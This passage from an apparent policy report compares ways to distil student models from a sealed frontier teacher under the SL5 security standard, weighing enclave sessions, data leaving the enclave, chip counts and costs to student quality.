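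OpenAI's experiment is more worrying. The teacher's tasks were programming and defensive security, but the student that saw the teacher's full reasoning became better at exploiting software than the one that saw summaries. OpenAI concluded that large amounts of full reasoning can teach skills beyond the original tasks, even when every task was legitimate. Leaving out dangerous topics is therefore likely to work better for specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a particular pathogen, than for hacking, which draws on the same abilities as the programming customers want. A thief can also retrain a stolen student, so a developer would have to test both whether the released student has the dangerous skills and how quickly further training brings them back.

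## Which arrangements reduce the exposure, and what do they cost?

Running the teacher in short sessions reduces the exposure with the least sacrifice. One rack of 72 chips can generate a dataset of 10 billion tokens in two to six days, and the weights can then go back into storage. The student gets no feedback on its own mistakes from this session, but a second session of about an hour could probably provide much of that feedback for mathematics and programming. Training the student inside the enclave gives it much fuller access to the teacher, but puts more machines, software and people inside the boundary.

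### Five arrangements on the running example

The table uses the chip speeds assumed earlier. In the second row, the student has already trained on plain text and learns from the teacher's probabilities only for its last trillion tokens, as NVIDIA's students did. In the fifth row, the developer adds a mid-sized teacher with 500 billion parameters, 50 billion of them active.

| Arrangement | Teacher runs for | Chips in the enclave | Data that leaves | Exposed outside the enclave | Likely cost to the student |
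|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write one dataset, then store the teacher | 2–6 days | 72 | 20 GB | Dataset, student | No feedback on its own mistakes; new skills wait for the next session |
| Train the student inside and release only its weights | 30 days | 200 | 200 GB | Student | Little loss of quality, but engineers can't adjust the training quickly |
| Release text but never probabilities | 2–6 days | 72 | 20 GB, instead of 1.3 TB with short probability lists | Dataset, student | Learns less from each token |
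| Use the teacher only for a small dataset or for grading | 2–15 hours | 72 | 10 MB–1 GB | Small dataset or grades, student | Improves in only a few skills |
| Teach a mid-sized model, which does the bulk work outside | 2–6 days | 72 | 20 GB | Dataset, student, mid-sized teacher | Probably small for ordinary text, larger for the hardest problems |

The writing times assume that the developer keeps everything the teacher writes. If the developer discards as much as assumed earlier, two to six days would become one to three and a half months.

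For the second row, the enclave has to hold the chips for the teacher's scoring and for the student's training:

$$\frac{2\times(2\times10^{11})\times10^{12} + 6\times(2\times10^{10})\times10^{12}}{10^{15}\times86{,}400\times30} \approx 154 + 46 = 200 \text{ chips}$$

In the fifth row, the sealed teacher only writes the small dataset that trains the mid-sized model. If the mid-sized model then processes 10 trillion tokens in a month, it needs

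$$\frac{2\times(5\times10^{10})\times10^{13}}{10^{15}\times86{,}400\times30} \approx 390 \text{ chips}$$

for scoring, or 1,200 to 3,900 for writing. All of these are outside the enclave. The sealed teacher would need 4,600 to 15,000 chips inside it to write the same amount.

### A second session instead of a live teacher

A developer may be able to keep most of the benefit of on-policy distillation even if it puts the teacher in storage after one dataset. Wu, Han and Cai (2026) tested a way to do this in *Lightning OPD*. They first trained a student on a teacher's written answers. The student then wrote one answer to each of 17,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 programming problems, and the teacher scored these answers once. The rest of the training used the stored scores. The table shows the results for a student of 8 billion parameters and a teacher of 32 billion.

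| Training | Average on three mathematics tests | Average on two programming tests | GPU-hours after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers only | 50.8% | 40.8% | – |
| Written answers, then live scores | 55.6% | 44.2% | 120 |
| Written answers, then stored scores | 57.0% | 46.7% | 30 |

The teacher's scoring took only 4 of the 30 GPU-hours. If the 47,000 answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the example teacher could score them in about 45 minutes on one rack, and the scores would fill less than 1 GB. Loading the weights and getting the custodians' approval might well take longer than the scoring.

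The method requires the same teacher to write the answers and score the student. When Wu and colleagues used a different model for scoring, the result on AIME 2024 fell by 6.8 points with stored scores and 3.7 with live ones. The larger drop erased the second stage's entire gain. A developer therefore can't safely use an outside model to write all the answers and the sealed teacher only to score.

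Stored scores also failed on a different kind of task. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* describes tests of a 4-billion-parameter student that answered questions by running several searches and reading the results. The main measure was F1, which reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the student's average F1 over five tests was 45.2 before this stage of training. Live scores raised it to 48.4, but stored scores lowered it to 42.1. The same thing happened with a second teacher.

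The researchers explain that a single stored score can show that a token was too likely, but not which token should replace it. With a live teacher, the student keeps trying other tokens and getting scores for them. The researchers therefore stored the probabilities of several likely tokens at selected positions, with one entry for all the rest. This raised the average to 49.5, slightly above the average with live scores, and took 14 GPU-hours of training instead of 146. For tasks that involve many steps and outside tools, a developer would probably have to let more data out of the enclave or keep the teacher running.

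### The price of withholding probabilities

A rule against releasing probabilities greatly reduces the amount of data that leaves, but doesn't change how long the teacher runs. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* stored 116 GB of scores for 906 million tokens, or 128 bytes per token. At that rate, a dataset of 10 billion tokens would come with 1.3 TB of scores, nearly two thirds the size of the teacher.

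Those lists already held only the 15 most likely tokens and two markers for the start and end of the reasoning. Students trained on them scored 47.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.4% for students trained on the full probabilities. But in another model family, students trained on the top 13 or 26 tokens never produced the marker that ends their reasoning, while lists of the top 131 worked.

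The experiment didn't include a student trained on text alone, so it can't show how much a ban on probabilities would hurt a student's performance. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from a family of small models by the French company Mistral. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model became wordy and repetitive when trained on written reasoning alone, and sometimes never finished an answer. Training it on another model's probabilities reduced the problem and made later reinforcement learning more stable. The paper doesn't describe this problem for the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so a student with 200 billion might learn well from text alone.

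A strict ban would also rule out the hour-long scoring session. That seems unwarranted, since the file is under 1 GB and a trusted machine could recompute every number in it in another 45 minutes. A better rule would ban lists of probabilities but allow single scores that are rounded and recomputed before release.

### Training the student inside the enclave

Some students need far more data than a slow link can carry. Storing 128 probabilities for each of a trillion tokens takes about 500 TB. If the student trains next to the teacher, only the student's 200 GB has to leave, which is 2,500 times less.

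In the SL5 Standard, control SC-7(21), *Isolation of System Components*, determines what belongs in an enclave. Under this control, a student's training would normally stay outside, but Thiergart and colleagues let developers move a system inside if it would otherwise use up too much of the outbound limit.

The student's training machines then have to be in the same building as the teacher, which is easy to arrange for 200 chips, or about three racks. The rule matters more if the developer lacks space and puts the student in a second enclave elsewhere, because large transfers between enclaves have to go by encrypted drive, with safeguards for the journey. If a courier exchanged drives between the two sites once a day, on-policy distillation with 150 steps, each needing new scores, would take five months. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges by drive as a speculative way to do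 reinforcement learning across sites, and accept that training spread over several enclaves may be infeasible.

Training methods that need less communication might help, but the developer would still need drives. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the non-profit research institute MIRI, describes one such method, DiLoCo, in which groups of machines train separately for perhaps 100 steps before they combine their results. For the example student, each exchange would be about 200 GB at one byte per parameter, which would take 300 days over the link sized for the small dataset.

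Training the student inside the enclave lets it learn from the teacher's exact probabilities without any of the teacher's weights leaving, because the output matrix stays in the enclave. Khanbayov and Kurban point out that one store of hidden states can also serve several students and different training losses.

The disadvantages are mostly about software and staff. The student adds only 46 chips to the teacher's 154, but it also requires training code, which is harder to secure than inference code, and a trillion tokens of outside text that need screening. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the training code would be inside the enclave, one rack away from the teacher. If the student were trained outside the enclave, the same flaw would expose only the teacher's outputs.

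Engineers also like to adjust a training run midway. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a final stage in which the developers tracked the model's abilities continuously and could change the mix of data and the set of active teachers. The enclave's ban on interactive programming would make this difficult. Staff could approve a range of settings in advance, but any change to the code would have to wait for testing and signing.

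For a small text dataset, the disadvantages of training the student inside the sealed environment outweigh the benefit, since 20 GB of text can leave safely over a slow link and is easier to check than a student's weights. Training inside makes more sense when the student needs the teacher's detailed probabilities for hundreds of billions of tokens.

### Saving the teacher for small jobs

The shortest sessions in the table are for writing small datasets and for grading. The teacher could write 47,000 worked answers of 10,000 tokens each in two to seven hours on one rack, producing about 1 GB of text. Grading 10 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 15 hours and produce 10 MB of grades.

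The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that a few tens of thousands of well-chosen problems can noticeably improve a model. But their student had already trained on written answers from the same teacher, and they tested only mathematics and programming. A set this small wouldn't give a student broad knowledge, which would have to come almost entirely from other sources.

Grading is harder to do in one session when the student keeps writing new answers. A separate model could grade them instead, as in Mistral's recipe, where the developers trained a model to predict which of two answers is better and used it to rank the student's answers during training. A sealed teacher could label 10 million pairs of answers in one or two days, and the developer could train such a judge on those labels elsewhere. At one bit per label, only 1.25 MB would have to leave the enclave. The judge would probably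 make more mistakes than the teacher, especially on answers it couldn't have written itself.

### A mid-sized teacher for the bulk work

Using a model between the teacher and the student is an established technique. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) explains that this replaces one difficult step with several easier ones, because neighbouring models in the chain are more alike than the original teacher and the final student.

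*LANTERN* (2025) compares training a student directly from a large teacher with training it through a model of intermediate size. The task was narrow: explaining whether a person suits a job. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student 0.5 billion, and the researchers scored the student's explanations from 0 to 1 by their overlap with reference texts. Direct training scored 0.714, while training through a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.773. A 3-billion-parameter intermediate did just as well. *MiCoTA* (2025) also uses an intermediate teacher, but for reasoning. This teacher is about half the size of the original and reasons at about half the length, so the student has less to imitate at once.

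Mistral's experience is more relevant here because its models are larger and it tried two teachers. It made models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters from a parent of 24 billion. Its engineers cut the parent down to 14 billion, trained the result on the parent's probabilities, cut that model down again, and so on. The smaller models trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, while the comparable Llama 3 and Qwen3 models used 15 and 36 trillion. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% and its parent 81.0%.

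The engineers also tried a much stronger teacher, Mistral Medium 3. In pretraining it produced a worse student than the 24-billion-parameter parent did, even though the engineers didn't count the extra compute it needed. In post-training the stronger teacher was better. This is good evidence for the fifth arrangement, in which a mid-sized model handles the trillions of tokens of pretraining and the sealed teacher supplies a small amount of post-training data. Mistral also found that a post-trained teacher gave better results in pretraining, particularly in mathematics and code. The developer could therefore train the mid-sized model on the sealed teacher's dataset before using it as the pretraining teacher.

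The arrangement adds another model worth stealing. The mid-sized teacher's 500 GB of weights would be outside the enclave, though still on the air-gapped SL5 Network. A thief who took them would have a stronger model than the public student. If the mid-sized teacher were capable enough to pass the developer's threshold for protection, it would have to move into the enclave, along with its thousands of chips.

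### Can a competitive company work in batches?

One argument that these drawbacks are bearable is that storing the teacher's outputs often takes less compute. In the experiments above, stored scores cut the GPU-hours by a factor of 4 to 11. A developer under competitive pressure therefore has a reason besides security to choose this method.

The developer can also shorten the sessions by using more chips. Suppose it releases eight students a year and each needs a new dataset of 10 billion tokens, with the heavy losses from filtering and removed reasoning. One rack would need between eight months and more than two years to generate a year's datasets. Sixteen racks could do it in 15 to 51 days, and the weights would be in storage for the rest of the year. But 1,152 chips would then hold readable weights during each session, with the repairs and supply-chain risks that come with them.

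The opposing argument is that a company competing with rivals won't wait for the next session. A release may reveal a weakness that needs fixing that week, or a competitor may launch something the company's customers want. If 20 product teams each asked for one two-day session a month, they would need 480 days of rack time a year, enough to keep one rack running all year. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other leading companies don't do the same. Managers would then face constant pressure to make the sessions longer and more frequent.

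DeepSeek's practice shows how many teachers engineers use when access is easy. The final training stage of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used over 40, compared with more than ten for DeepSeek-V4. However, most of these teachers were specialists in particular subjects, and the company wasn't trying to keep any of them sealed. It could switch between them with almost no overhead, so it had no reason to limit the number.

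The computing costs and a delay of a few days for a planned dataset both look bearable. Losing the freedom to experiment is a bigger problem, because a team that can use the teacher only once a quarter has to guess in advance what the student will need. This problem is greatest for multi-step work with tools, where the simplest stored scores made the student worse. It isn't clear that any of these results apply to a student of 200 billion parameters, since the students in these experiments were far smaller.

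### What the SL5 Standard leaves open

This comparison depends on several points that the standard leaves unsettled. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If separate racks are enough, a developer could train the student a few metres from the teacher without putting both behind the same boundary. They also don't know whether approaches such as pre-verified blocks of computation will work for training as well as for inference, or whether suitable chips will be available in time, and both doubts count against training inside the enclave.

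It is also unclear whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a major state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The standard allows such links between sites on the wider SL5 Network if they use at least two devices from different suppliers. If these links turn out to be unsafe, a developer that trains its student models at another site would have to send even a small dataset by courier.

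The standard suggests government help mainly where private companies lack access or legal powers. The US government and its contractors can use encryption devices certified to a higher level than those a company can normally buy, and a trusted supplier programme for some components. Vetting staff properly may require classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. State privacy laws in California and Illinois may make it difficult to monitor staff there. The company's own security chief would certify the building, and the standard leaves open whether that gives any real assurance compared with government accreditation.

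Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the government to own them, with companies helping to run them. A teacher that runs in short sessions on one rack would not need a facility that large and could probably fit into one of the small pilot facilities he proposes for inference. A developer that wanted to pretrain its students beside the teacher would have to wait for the full-scale data centres.
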